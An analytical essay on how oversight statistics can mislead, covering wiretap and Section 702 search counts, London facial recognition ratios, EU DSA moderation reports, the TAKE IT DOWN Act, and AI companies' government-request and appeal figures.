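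Convictions also take time. In 2024 prosecutors reported 717 convictions from that year's wiretaps and 890 from wiretaps that had ended in earlier years. About 365 of the 890 came from wiretaps that ended in 2023. Those wiretaps had roughly 457 convictions in their first annual report, so one more year raised the count by about 80%. The 503 convictions for 2025 will presumably grow in the same way, so comparing them with an older year's total after several updates would make recent wiretaps look less useful than they are. A regime can avoid this by tracking each year's measures separately and reporting their cumulative results after one, two and five years.

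The figures on reach are harder to find. According to the *Wiretap Report 2005*, the average order that year intercepted the communications of 107 people, and 22% of the intercepted communications were incriminating. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts still publishes a yearly table of interceptions, but neither the text of the 2024 report nor the courts' summary for 2025 gives either average. If wiretaps still reach about 107 people each, investigators overhear roughly 30 people for every arrest. That estimate combines figures from twenty years apart, so it indicates only the order of magnitude. The number of people reached can't be inferred from the number of messages. One federal wiretap in Louisiana captured 2,084,741 messages in 59 days in 2024, which could have come from a dozen suspects or from thousands of people.

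Encryption bears more directly on suitability. In 2025 investigators encountered encrypted messages in 525 wiretaps. In 486 of these, or 28% of all wiretaps that year, they intercepted at least some messages they could not decrypt.

One extreme entry can distort an average cost. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts put the average cost of a wiretap in 2023 at about $1.7 million, because wiretaps in one investigation in Suffolk, New York, had a reported total cost of $4.5 billion. That is surely a mistake, since the average was about $81,000 a year later. The two 2023 figures are also inconsistent, because $4.5 billion divided among the roughly 2,100 wiretaps reported that year would come to more than $2.1 million each. The Suffolk entry would have had almost no effect on a median. Outsiders can spot the mistake only because the courts publish enough detail to check, which is a good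 reason for other regimes to do the same.

### FBI searches for Americans

Section 702 of the surveillance act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The surveillance court approves the categories of information and the procedures once a year. The collected communications include messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and the FBI can search them for an American's name, phone number or email address. Officials call these searches U.S. person queries, while critics call them backdoor searches because the FBI does not need a warrant.

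ODNI reports 5,518 such searches in the year to November 2024 and 7,413 in the year to November 2025, a rise of 34%. *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, reports that 38% of searches in 2024 and 28% in 2025 returned any Section 702 information. Multiplying each year's total by its percentage gives the number of searches that returned information.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
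| Searches for Americans | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| Share that returned anything | 38% | 28% |
| Productive searches | about 2,100 | about 2,080 |
| Searches per productive search | 2.6 | 3.6 |

The FBI ran 1,895 more searches and got almost the same number of results. The difference between 2,100 and 2,080 is smaller than the error from rounding the percentages. The Record's *New data shows increase in FBI searches of Americans’ data last year* (2026) quotes an FBI letter that gives another reason the shares are approximate. The FBI counts a repeated search once, but a search that finds nothing in March may find something in June, after more messages have come in.

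A smaller database does not seem to explain the fall in yield. The FBI receives data on only some Section 702 targets, and that share fell from 3.67% to 3.02%. But the total number of targets rose by 20%, to 349,823, so the FBI had data on about 10,600 targets in 2025, compared with 10,700 the year before.

A change in the kind of search is a more likely explanation. Prosecutors sometimes have to check whether the government holds evidence that would help a defendant, and the FBI's searches for this purpose rose from 113 to 1,081. FBI staff looked at results from only 245 of the 1,081. A search of this kind is still useful when it finds nothing, because the prosecutor then knows there is nothing to hand over. ODNI argues more broadly that an empty search may show that a traveller who shares a terrorist's name is someone else, and so spare that person further investigation. That is a fair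 point, but by that argument any result would count as a success. A regime that wants credit for empty searches should record beforehand what each search is meant to establish, and then report how many people the searches cleared.

Agents also ran more searches as "batch jobs", which cover a whole list of names or numbers at once, such as all the contacts in a captured phone. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), these searches rose from 673 to 3,486. That increase is larger than the increase in all searches for Americans, so individual searches fell if the FBI counted both on the same basis. Most people in a list of contacts are probably of no interest, so a lower yield would be unsurprising.

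Batches also make reach hard to measure. If one name in a batch of 50 belongs to an American, the FBI counts all 50 as searches for Americans. A single American may also have ten identifiers, each counted separately, and the legal term "U.S. person" includes some companies. So 7,413 searches could correspond to far fewer than 7,413 Americans. In the first half of 2021 the count reached 3,171,012, almost entirely because one user ran several huge batches to look for possible victims of a Russian cyberattack.

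That case also shows why the purpose of a search matters. Someone the FBI looks up to warn about hackers may have no complaint, or a different one from someone it suspects of spying. Since January 2025 the FBI has had to estimate how many search terms it used mainly to protect the person in question and how many concerned a target or subject of an investigation. Its first estimates were 786 and 3,934. These leave more than a third of the year's 7,413 searches in neither group, although that total includes one extra month.

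Fewer searches may not mean a better balance. The FBI ran 57,094 in 2023, and even after the latest rise the total was 87% lower. Staff at the oversight board, an independent federal agency, welcomed the decline but worried that agents were also skipping searches they should run, because of the paperwork, the constant audits and the fear of punishment for small mistakes. The Justice Department had heard anecdotally that some agents read through the data by hand instead. If so, the published number of searches would fall while agents read more of other people's messages.

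### What 98.9% compliance covers

*Section 702 by the Numbers* also gives a compliance rate of 98.9% for searches that the FBI identified as searches for Americans and that Justice Department lawyers then reviewed. A compliant search followed the rules, chiefly the requirement that the agent have a specific factual basis to think the search reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. Yet 72% of the searches in 2025 found nothing. Both figures can be right, because "reasonably likely" need not mean more likely than not, and searches on behalf of defendants fall under an exception. Still, if agents' written reasons regularly pass review and the searches regularly find nothing, reviewers may be accepting weak reasons. Publishing how often each type of search finds something would let outsiders examine that.

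One person's mistakes can also change a compliance rate substantially. From December 2023 to May 2024, the non-compliance rate for all FBI searches was 5.29%, but it would have been 1.61% without the errors of one analyst who had misunderstood the rules. Batches can magnify a single error, because one unjustified name makes the whole batch non-compliant.

The more serious objection is that the FBI also searched in a way it did not log. From 2014 one of its systems had a "participants filter". After an initial search, an agent could pick a person from a list of those in contact with a foreign target and see only that person's messages. The Justice Department raised the matter in August 2024 and decided in February 2025 that each use was a new search. The FBI switched the filter off, rebuilt it to record each use and prompt agents for a justification, and switched it on again, but nobody can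 now count the earlier uses.

The Brennan Center for Justice's *FISA Section 702* (2026) concludes that the true number of searches for 2024 is "unknown and likely unknowable", and that the reported compliance cannot be taken at face value because nobody audited the filtered searches. Goitein made the same point to the Senate on the centre's behalf in *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* (2026). The oversight board's staff considered the privacy risk minimal, in a report that the board did not vote on. The filter nearly always showed a subset of messages that the first search had already returned, and the Justice Department thought most filtered searches would have met the standard.

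The staff's argument is reasonable about exposure, but it does not make the statistics reliable. An agent could start with a foreign target, which does not count as a search for an American, and then use the filter to pick out an American correspondent. The agent would see no new messages, but would have singled out an American without the approval and written reason that the law had required since April 2024. The effect on the compliance rate depends on how many unlogged searches agents made and what share of them were compliant, and both numbers are unknown. With 5,000 unlogged searches on top of the 7,413 logged ones, the overall rate would be 91% instead of 98.9% if 80% of the unlogged searches were compliant, and slightly above 98.9% if all of them were.

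The figures for 2025 may have the same gap. In March 2026 the surveillance court issued a classified opinion that found compliance problems with filtering tools, according to Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026). The Brennan Center for Justice, relying on newspaper reports, describes a second FBI filter and similar ones at the National Security Agency and the CIA. The American Prospect (2026), relying on leaked talking points, reports that the court told the agencies to re-engineer the tools. EPIC sued for the opinion in November 2026. Until the government releases it, outsiders cannot tell how many searches the published totals omit. An oversight regime that publishes a compliance rate should therefore list every tool that can perform the regulated act and state which ones keep logs.

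### Faces, alerts and arrests in London

Live facial recognition has an even wider reach. Police point a camera at a street, and software compares each passing face with a watchlist of wanted people. If a face is similar enough, the system alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned 3,147,436 faces, received 2,077 alerts (ten of them false) and made 962 arrests, according to its *Live Facial Recognition Annual Report* (2025).

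| Ratio | Result |
|---|---|
| False alerts ÷ faces scanned | 0.0003%, or 1 in 315,000 |
| False alerts ÷ alerts | 0.5%, or 1 in 208 |
| Arrests ÷ alerts | 46% |
| Faces scanned ÷ arrests | 3,272 |

Both false-alert rates count the same ten mistakes, but the rate per alert is about 1,500 times the rate per face. The rate per face is a passer-by's risk of being wrongly flagged, while the rate per alert is the chance that the person an officer is about to stop is the wrong one. Both rates are low here, but the rate per face can be low even when many alerts are wrong. Fussey and Murray (2019), two academics who observed the force's earlier trials, could verify only eight of 42 alerts as correct, while the police, dividing by faces, cited an error rate of about one in 1,000.

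The rate per alert also depends on the base rate, as it did for the fraud detector. If the police scanned as many faces on streets with a tenth as many wanted people, they could still expect about ten false alerts but only about 207 true ones, and the rate per alert would rise from 0.5% to 4.6%. A force should publish both rates, along with the size of the watchlist, because a longer list makes each passer-by more likely to resemble somebody on it.

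Nearly all of the alerts identified the right person, but more than half did not lead to an arrest. Officers may, for example, stop a convicted sex offender to check that he is obeying a court order, and let him go if he is. Whether that counts as a success depends on the purpose the police recorded when they put him on the list. An arrest also does not show that the camera was necessary, since officers might have found some of the 962 people at home.

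The number of faces scanned per arrest is useful for comparing one camera deployment with another, but not for comparing cameras with wiretaps. The 3,272 faces per arrest are far more than the 30 or so people per arrest estimated for wiretaps, but a wiretap intrudes more on each person. It lets investigators listen to private conversations for a month or more, whereas most people who pass a camera lose their anonymity only for a moment. The number of faces also overstates the number of people, because a commuter who passes the same camera ten times is counted ten times.

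### What the EU will count

The EU AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Except in urgent cases, Article 5(3) requires a judge or an independent authority to approve each use beforehand, and they may approve it only if it is necessary and proportionate. The approval must limit the time, the area and the people sought. If the judge or authority rejects an urgent use that has already begun, the police must stop at once and delete the data.

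Under the next four paragraphs of the article, a country must pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions. For each use, police must notify the national regulator that enforces the Act and the national data protection authority. These two bodies send the European Commission a yearly report on a template from the Commission, which must include the number of decisions on authorisation requests and their result. The Commission then publishes an annual report based on the combined national data, without sensitive operational details. The rules have applied since February 2025, but the article sets no date for the template or the first report.

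The required minimum is therefore a count of approvals and refusals, which has all the weaknesses of the surveillance court's old statistics. The minimum does not include the number of faces scanned, alerts, false alerts or arrests. A country with three approvals would report the same numbers whether the cameras ran for an hour outside one station or for weeks across a city centre. A refusal could mean that nobody was scanned, or that police scanned thousands of people in an urgent case before the authority stopped them. A country with no approvals may have cautious police, or may never have passed a law allowing the technology.

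The Commission could fix much of this in the template, because the article lists what the template must include but does not forbid additions. The London police publish the numbers of faces, alerts and arrests without identifying anyone, so it is hard to see why such totals would count as sensitive operational data. The authorities could also compare the number of uses with the number of approvals, since police have to notify them of each use.

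### Comparing yields between groups

Averages can hide unequal treatment. Eight of the ten false alerts in London involved Black people. Ten cases are too few to give a precise rate, and a proper comparison would also need to account for how many of the people scanned were Black. For measures with more hits, outsiders often use the outcome test, which the economist Gary Becker proposed. If police find drugs in 40% of the white drivers' cars they search but only 20% of the Black drivers' cars, they seem to be searching Black drivers on weaker evidence.

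The test has a well-known flaw called infra-marginality. Discrimination depends on the threshold of suspicion at which officers search people, so the relevant people are those who only just meet it. But the yield averages over everyone searched, including people far above the threshold, and one group can have more of those people than another. In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 200 drivers. In both groups, 100 drivers have a 10% chance of carrying drugs. The other 100 have a 40% chance in group A and a 70% chance in group B.

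| Rule the officers follow | Yield in group A | Yield in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Search anyone with a chance of 30% or more | 40 of 100 (40%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Keep that rule for A, but search everyone in B | 40 of 100 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

Under the first rule, the officers treat both groups alike, but the test suggests they are too hard on group A. Under the second, they search 100 people in group B who would not have been searched if they were in group A, but the test shows no problem.

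Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, found that this can mislead in practice as well as in theory. They examined 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and developed an alternative, the threshold test. It uses the share of drivers searched and the share of searches that succeed to estimate how risk varies within each group and how much suspicion officers require before they search. The test still depends on assumptions about how risk is spread, since nobody observes an officer's suspicion directly. In the example, the search rate under the second rule is 50% for group A and 100% for group B, which alone would give a reader reason to look further.

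An oversight regime could make the comparison easier by having officials sort the strength of their evidence into a few broad grades before they act. The report would then give the number of people considered, the number searched and the number of hits for each group and grade. In the example, the table would show 100 searches and ten hits in the weakest grade for group B, and no searches in that grade for group A. Officials could still grade the same evidence more harshly for one group, so someone who cannot see which group each person belongs to should regrade a sample of the files.

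## Takedown reports from platforms and AI companies

Platforms make far more decisions than courts do. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) counted 184 million moderation decisions that Facebook logged in the EU in the second half of 2025, or about 42,000 an hour. Facebook made more decisions in an average hour than the US surveillance court made from 1979 to 2013. An outsider could re-examine only a tiny share of Facebook's decisions, so the public relies mostly on totals that the companies compile about themselves.

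### From Google's first counts to the EU database

An early example is the Government Requests tool, which Google launched in April 2010 to show how often governments asked it for user data or told it to remove content (Google, 2010). The first figures covered July to December 2009. Google received 3,580 data requests and 123 removal requests from the United States in that period and complied with 80.5% of the removal requests, according to The Next Web's *Google Launches 'Government Request Tool' To Show Censorship Requests* (2010).

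According to Technology Liberation Front's *New Google Tool Discloses Censorship & User Data Requests from Governments* (2010), Google showed a country's total only if it exceeded 30 data requests or 10 removal requests. Google also omitted data requests in civil cases, private copyright notices, and countries such as China that prohibit the release of such numbers. A country left blank on the map could therefore have sent a handful of requests or thousands. Ozer (2010) wrote in *Google Announces New Tool To Track Information Requests From Governments*, a post for the American Civil Liberties Union, that nobody could yet tell how many requests Google had complied with. Given the 80.5% figure, that was presumably true only of requests for user data.

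Companies remove most content under their own rules rather than at a government's request. In 2018 a group of campaigners and academics drew up the voluntary Santa Clara Principles, which ask companies to publish how many posts they remove and accounts they suspend under those rules, to tell the people affected, and to let them appeal. In a 2023 comparison summarised by Trujillo and colleagues, Urman and Makhortykh found that platforms met the principles unevenly, including on government requests.

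The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) made reporting compulsory. When a platform acts under the law or its own rules to remove a post, limit its visibility or suspend an account, it must send a statement of reasons to a public database "without undue delay". Each database entry gives the ground for the decision, the type of content and whether software was involved, but doesn't identify the user or include the content. Services must also publish a report of totals at least once a year, or twice a year for very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU).

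Until recently, each company chose its own format for these reports. The first reports in a common template were due in February 2026 and, for the largest platforms, covered the second half of 2025. The template's categories now match the database's. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), this lets outsiders check one record against the other at scale.

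### 630 million entries and the platforms' own totals

Trujillo and colleagues compared all 630.27 million entries that eight platforms sent to the database in the second half of 2025 with the platforms' reports for the same six months. Most entries record actions that a platform took, without an outside complaint, against content that broke its own rules. The database and the reports should in principle show the same number of these actions.

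| Platform | Entries in the database | Platform's own total | Own total ÷ entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million | 0.93 |
| YouTube (ads) | 48.98 million | 48.25 million | 0.99 |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million | 1.05 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million | 1.09 |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million | 1.5 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million | 27 |
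| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million | 29 |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.17 million | 29.95 million | about 180 |
| X | none | 20.87 million | – |

Together, the platforms' reports contain about 169 million more of these actions than the database does. TikTok accounts for more than half of that difference, although its ratio is much less extreme than YouTube's.

Part of the gap may be lawful. The DSA does not require a statement of reasons for deceptive high-volume commercial content, which is roughly spam, and a platform may still count spam in its totals. That could explain much of the gap at LinkedIn or YouTube, but outsiders can't tell unless the platforms publish how many removals they left out of the database for that reason.

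Platforms may also have labelled the same action differently in the database and in their own reports. Snapchat's database entries include 1,755,538 actions that followed an ordinary notice of illegal content, while its report has only 2,961. Perhaps Snapchat labelled the same actions as responses to notices in the database and as its own initiative in the report. But Snapchat sent only 2.45 million entries of any kind, so different labels cannot account for most of the 19.79 million actions in its report.

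The platforms' own figures and the database also differ on smaller counts, such as actions taken after notices from trusted flaggers. These are organisations that national regulators recognise as experts on illegal content, and platforms must deal with their notices first. YouTube reported 84 actions after such notices, but the database has one. X reported 922 and Pinterest 362, but the database has none for either.

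X's records differ most. X sent about 220,000 entries, all of them about illegal content, and almost none in the first 56 days of the period. It labelled nearly all of them "synthetic media", a category for AI-made or manipulated content, and only a few dozen as text, although X is mainly a text service. It recorded practically every decision as made without automation and on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. They rated X's database entries the worst of the eight, at 1 out of 5, but its report of totals among the best, at 4.67 out of 5. They suspect separate teams prepare the two.

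Anyone who used the synthetic media label to measure how much AI-made content platforms remove would find about 218,000 removals on X and none on TikTok, because TikTok never used the label.

Several platforms filed their entries late. The median delay between a decision and its entry was 30.9 days at X and 17.6 days at TikTok, which sent nothing on 36 days. Pinterest sent nothing for 16 days in October and then caught up. LinkedIn and Snapchat usually filed on the same day, and YouTube a day later. These delays limit what the database can be used for. A researcher who downloaded it a week after an election would probably have missed most of TikTok's decisions about that election. The delays do not show how long the content stayed online.

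A platform's report and its database entries can have similar totals but differ in the details. YouTube's two counts of actions against ads differ by less than 2%, but the share attributed to automated systems is much larger in its report than in its database entries. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no database entry as fully automated. The reports also include accuracy scores for automated moderation, which the platforms calculated themselves.

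YouTube acted on user content on its own initiative about 170,000 times according to the database, but 30 million times according to the report. Either figure would have looked plausible alone. Outsiders could spot the contradiction without seeing any videos because the law requires two records of the same decisions, but they still don't know which figure is wrong.

Agreement between the records is weaker evidence than disagreement. Facebook's two counts are within 7% of each other, but if Facebook compiles both from one internal log, any decision missing from the log is missing from both counts. A second record is more useful when someone else keeps it. For example, trusted flaggers must publish annual reports on the notices they send, and outsiders could compare these with the platforms' figures. Trujillo and colleagues compared YouTube's user count with population statistics. YouTube reported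 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, although the country's residents, businesses and monthly foreign tourists add up to about 28.5 million.

They recommend clearer definitions, particularly of automated moderation, and software that checks each report against the template before publication. Such software would catch a wrong language code, but it would also have to compare the report with the database to catch 20 million missing entries. A regulator could run that comparison itself and require platforms to publish an explanation for any gap of more than, say, 5%.

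### Counting rules that change the total

Germany fined Facebook €2 million in July 2019 for under-reporting complaints about unlawful content. A German law known as NetzDG required large platforms to report on such complaints every six months. Facebook had two complaint channels but counted only complaints made through the one set up for this law, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook hit with fine for under-reporting illegal content complaints in Germany* (2019). Basic Thinking (2019) quotes Germany's Federal Office of Justice, which found that the report listed only a fraction of users' complaints and so gave the public a distorted picture. Facebook said it would object, according to CMS Law-Now's *Facebook fined EUR 2 m for infringement of Germany's Network Enforcement Act* (2019).

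Facebook's figure may have been accurate for the channel it covered. But if only complaints made through the official form count, a company could lower its total by making the form harder to find. A report should therefore count complaints from every channel and show how many came through each.

The choice of unit can matter even more. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com and Tumblr, recorded two requests from EU governments in one table for the first half of 2024. Spain's request named one site and Italy's named 258, so the total is either two requests or 259 sites.

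Some companies use yet another unit, the action. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, if the company removes an item and also closes the user's account, it reports two actions. It also counts warnings as suspensions of service. Suppose 100 people each upload five forbidden images, and the company removes all 500 images, warns 90 of the people and closes the accounts of the other ten. Under these rules, it would report 600 actions, including 90 suspensions that were all warnings.

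The reported legal basis for a removal also often depends on how the platform labels it. A threat of violence may break both the law and a platform's rules. Trujillo and colleagues found that LinkedIn and Pinterest report such content only as a breach of their rules. Snapchat and TikTok state that everything they remove on their own initiative breaches their rules. Of the eight platforms, only Snapchat systematically marked when such content was also illegal, which it did in 28.9% of cases. If a platform reports no removals of illegal content, it may have recorded them all as breaches of its own rules.

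A government can benefit from ambiguous takedown statistics. If an official reports a post through the ordinary user form and the platform removes it under its own rules, the platform may count the report as a user complaint rather than a government request. The platform should record who asked for the removal separately from the rule it applied.

Compliance rates are as hard to interpret as court approval rates, and for the same reasons. It would help to know how many requests the platform carried out in full, carried out in part, refused, or never answered because the content was already gone.

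Reported response times also depend on how they are averaged. For each broad category of notices, OpenAI reports the median of the subcategories' medians, without weighting them by volume. Suppose a category has three subcategories: 10,000 notices with a median of one hour, five with a median of 100 hours, and three with a median of 200 hours. The published median would be 100 hours, even though the company dealt with at least half of all notices in about an hour.

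### The Take It Down Act

The most specific US takedown rule for AI-made content is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images, including realistic fakes, of identifiable people without their consent in certain circumstances. Since May 19, 2026, Section 3 has also required platforms to remove such images.

U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) requires platforms, within 48 hours of receiving a valid request, to remove an intimate image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The person in the image, or someone they authorise, must send a signed request that helps the platform find the image, briefly states a good-faith belief that its publication was not consensual, and includes contact details. The duty applies to public services that mainly host content from users, or that regularly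 publish intimate images without consent. It may therefore not cover an AI tool that makes a fake image privately for one user, but it does cover a site where that user posts the image.

It is unclear whether the removal duty covers fakes. The criminal sections distinguish "intimate visual depictions" from "digital forgeries", but the removal section mentions only the former, as the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) points out. A court could conclude that the duty excludes fakes, though the definitions also support including them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces the duty, treats fakes as covered.

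A platform that fails to comply may face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation. When enforcement began, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints and told platforms to be ready to demonstrate compliance. It has also written to a dozen websites about their duties, according to MLex's *US FTC warns companies about compliance with TAKE IT DOWN Act*.

Section 3 does not require platforms or the FTC to publish any statistics. In its guidance for businesses, the FTC says platforms should give each request an identifying number and tell the person who sent it whether they removed the image and, if not, why. Platforms that follow this advice will have most of the data for a public report, but publishing one is not part of the guidance.

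According to the Congressional Research Service, critics argue that people may falsely or mistakenly ask platforms to remove lawful images, and that whoever posted an image has no way to challenge a removal made in good faith. Section 3 provides no counter-notice and sets no penalty for a false request. US copyright law, by contrast, lets the person who posted the material object through a counter-notice, and someone who knowingly misrepresents an infringement can be liable for damages.

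The incentives also favour removal. Suppose a platform thinks a doubtful request has a one in ten chance of being valid. If the FTC imposed the maximum penalty for every violation, keeping the image would cost the platform about $5,300 on average. Removing it would cost almost nothing, because the Act protects platforms from claims over good-faith removals, even if the image turns out to be lawful. The real pressure is weaker, because the FTC won't pursue every case, the Act requires only reasonable compliance, and the protection applies only where the facts make it apparent that publication was unlawful. But keeping a doubtful image is still riskier than removing it, and a platform with thousands of requests and two days for each will probably remove many such images without much thought.

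Even complete figures on complaints to the FTC would not measure that problem, because the complaints concern images that stay up when they should come down. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) invites people to report a platform that has not removed an image or responded within 48 hours. The FTC's website also takes complaints about platforms that have no process for requesting removal. Neither category covers a photographer whose lawful picture has been removed.

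For the same reason, a platform could remove every image that anyone reported and have an excellent record with the FTC. Its removal rate would be 100%, and its median removal time might be a few minutes. An outsider would need to know how many requests the platform rejected as invalid, and what an independent reviewer concluded about a random sample of the removals.

### Government requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

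AI companies also receive government requests for their users' data. Every six months, OpenAI and Anthropic publish how many they received. Both count requests for content, such as what a user typed and what the AI answered, separately from requests for non-content data, such as a name or email address. The latest half-year for which both list figures is July to December 2025, in OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* and Anthropic's *Government Requests Report*.

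| July–December 2025 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Non-content requests | 224 | 20 |
| Non-content requests that led to disclosure | 146 (65%) | 7 (35%) |
| Content requests | 75 | 2 |
| Content requests that led to disclosure | 62 (83%) | 2 (100%) |
| Emergency requests | 10 | 0 |
| Emergency requests that led to disclosure | 1 (10%) | – |

The number of requests is growing quickly. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 for January to June 2026, made up of 620 non-content requests, 146 content requests and 28 emergency requests. The total was 71 in the second half of 2024 and 309 in the second half of 2025. Anthropic received none in the first half of 2025 and 22 in the second half, not counting seven requests to preserve data while an agency obtained the legal papers.

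Anthropic disclosed data for a smaller share of non-content requests than OpenAI, but that doesn't show that it protects its users better. Anthropic received only 20 such requests, and the two companies may have received different kinds. A request may lead to no disclosure because the company refused it, the agency dropped it, or the person had no account, and neither table separates these cases.

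The account figures are not comparable either. OpenAI counts the accounts whose data it disclosed (307 for non-content requests and 84 for content requests). Anthropic seems to count the accounts named in requests (55 and eight), whether or not it disclosed any data. To show how far it narrowed what governments asked for, each company would need to publish both the number of accounts named and the number whose data it disclosed.

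The most important missing figures for judging proportionality are how much data the companies disclosed in response to each request. A warrant for one conversation and a warrant for three years of conversations both count as one content request for one account. People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their legal troubles, so the difference in intrusion could be large. The companies could publish how many days of history they disclosed per account, how many requests came from each country, what kinds of offence the requests concerned, how many requests they challenged, and how many users they notified. Anthropic says it notifies users unless it believes the law forbids it or an emergency prevents it, but the table doesn't show how often it notified them.

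Companies report US national security requests only as ranges. OpenAI reported 0 to 249 for the second half of 2025, so it may have received none, or almost as many as its 309 other requests. Anthropic publishes its range after a one-year delay, and its latest was 0 to 99 for 2024.

Both tables also cover only demands for data. Google's tool counted government demands to remove content as early as 2010. A government might also demand that an AI company block a user, withdraw a feature or stop a model from answering questions on some subject, and a report on government requests should include these demands too.

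The DSA fills a small part of that gap by requiring reports to include orders from EU authorities to act against illegal content or provide information. OpenAI reported no such orders for 2025, for services that included ChatGPT and the video generator Sora 1. It counts only legally binding orders under two articles of the DSA, so the zero would not include informal requests. Its report on data requests doesn't list countries, so readers also can't tell whether any of those 309 requests came from EU police.

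Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and only those parts of its chatbot service, Claude.ai, that fall within the DSA. The company calls the format of the EU's reporting template "not always suitable for a service like Claude.ai", which is a reasonable complaint. The EU designed the template for services that host posts, while a chatbot's main safeguard is often to refuse a request, which leaves no post to remove. Much of Anthropic's enforcement is against accounts, and its *Transparency Hub* reports 11.4 million bans worldwide for the first half of 2026. A report for AI services should therefore list blocked prompts, withheld answers, removed files, warnings and closed accounts separately.

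The hub also shows why subtotals are worth publishing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearing house for reports of child abuse material. Anthropic lists three categories: matches with known images, new images that a classifier flagged, and other reports such as grooming. These add up to 14,825, which leaves 254 reports unexplained. There may be an innocent reason, such as a fourth category. The centre publishes its own yearly counts by company, so outsiders will be able to check the total against a record that Anthropic does not keep.

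### Figures that takedown reports need

A takedown report should first show who asked for each removal: a court, a police force, another government body, a trusted flagger, the person depicted, another user, or nobody, if the company found the content itself. For each source, it should give the number of requests, the number of items and accounts they named, and how many requests the company carried out in full, in part or not at all.

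The legal basis for takedowns needs at least three categories: the law alone, house rules alone, and both. Publishing the reviewer's category alongside the complaint's also helps. OpenAI sorts notices by the violation the sender alleged, even when its reviewers acted on a different one. If senders reported 1,000 cases of fraud and reviewers found fraud in 300, spam in 200 and no violation in 500, a table showing only the senders' figure would greatly exaggerate the amount of fraud.

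The median time to removal is a poor guide on its own. A platform could remove 940 of 1,000 images within an hour, leave the other 60 up for three weeks, and still have a median under an hour. The share removed within 48 hours and the time taken to remove 99% would reveal those 60 delays. The platform should measure time from the first request, even if it later asks the sender for more information, and should separately report the time taken to remove copies. The number of people who viewed an item before its removal is useful evidence of suitability, since removal achieves little if most of the audience has already seen the image.

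The count of restored items should include everything the company put back, whether after an appeal, a court order or its own review. A low count is weak evidence of accuracy if users have no way to appeal. Mistaken removals can also spread to other platforms. The FTC encourages companies to turn removed images into hashes, digital fingerprints that identify identical copies, and to share them with services such as StopNCII.org so that other platforms can block the same images. Restoring an image on one site does not undo the blocks elsewhere, so companies that share hashes should publish how many they later withdrew and how long that took.

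The DSA already requires online platforms to suspend, after a warning, the handling of notices from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones, and to report how many such suspensions they impose. The Take It Down Act has no equivalent requirement, but a platform could still publish what share of its rejected requests came from the most frequent senders, without naming them. If 20 senders accounted for 800 of 1,000 rejected requests, the platform could deal with most of the abuse by checking those senders more carefully, without making the form harder for everyone else. It should identify abusive senders by the high share of their requests that a reviewer found to be knowingly false, not by volume alone, because a woman whose images keep reappearing may send hundreds of valid requests.

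## What appeal and reversal rates measure

A reversal rate is the number of appeals that overturn the first decision divided by the number decided on their merits, so it covers only decisions that somebody challenged. In the second half of 2025, the largest online platforms in the EU reversed their original decision in about 39% of the user complaints they decided. This figure doesn't show what share of all their moderation decisions were wrong.

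### How cases drop out along the way

For an appeal to correct a wrongful suspension, the account's owner has to receive notice, be able to appeal, and go to the trouble of appealing. The platform then has to rule on the appeal, reverse its decision and restore the account. A hypothetical platform suspends 100,000 accounts, 10,000 of them wrongly.

| Stage | All accounts | Wrongly suspended accounts |
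|---|---|---|
| Suspended | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Owner received notice | 80,000 | 8,000 |
| Owner was able to appeal | 60,000 | 5,000 |
| Owner appealed | 6,000 | 2,500 |
| Platform ruled on the appeal | 5,000 | 2,200 |
| Platform reversed the suspension | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Platform restored the account | 1,800 | 1,800 |

The reversal rate is 2,000 out of 5,000, or 40%, although only 10% of the suspensions were wrong. The rate is higher because half of the wrongly suspended owners who could appeal did so, compared with about 6% of the rightly suspended owners who could. If both groups had appealed equally often, the rate would have been about 8%. Despite the high reversal rate, most of the wrongly suspended owners never got their accounts back.

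On real platforms, cases drop out at each of these stages. The DSA requires platforms to tell users about a restriction and how to contest it, but a user who no longer checks their registered email address may never find out. The appeal form can also be an obstacle. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the European Commission's provisional view is that Meta's process makes it difficult for users to explain why they disagree with a decision. Meta denies breaking the law.

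Some appeals also end without a ruling. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), covering January to June 2025, classes complaints as "decision omitted" when the user withdrew them, no decision was needed, or the user made them moot by fixing the problem. A quarter of the outcomes for unpaid content on the Google Play app store were classed this way. Google reversed 29% of the Play complaints it ruled on, or 22% of all those it closed.

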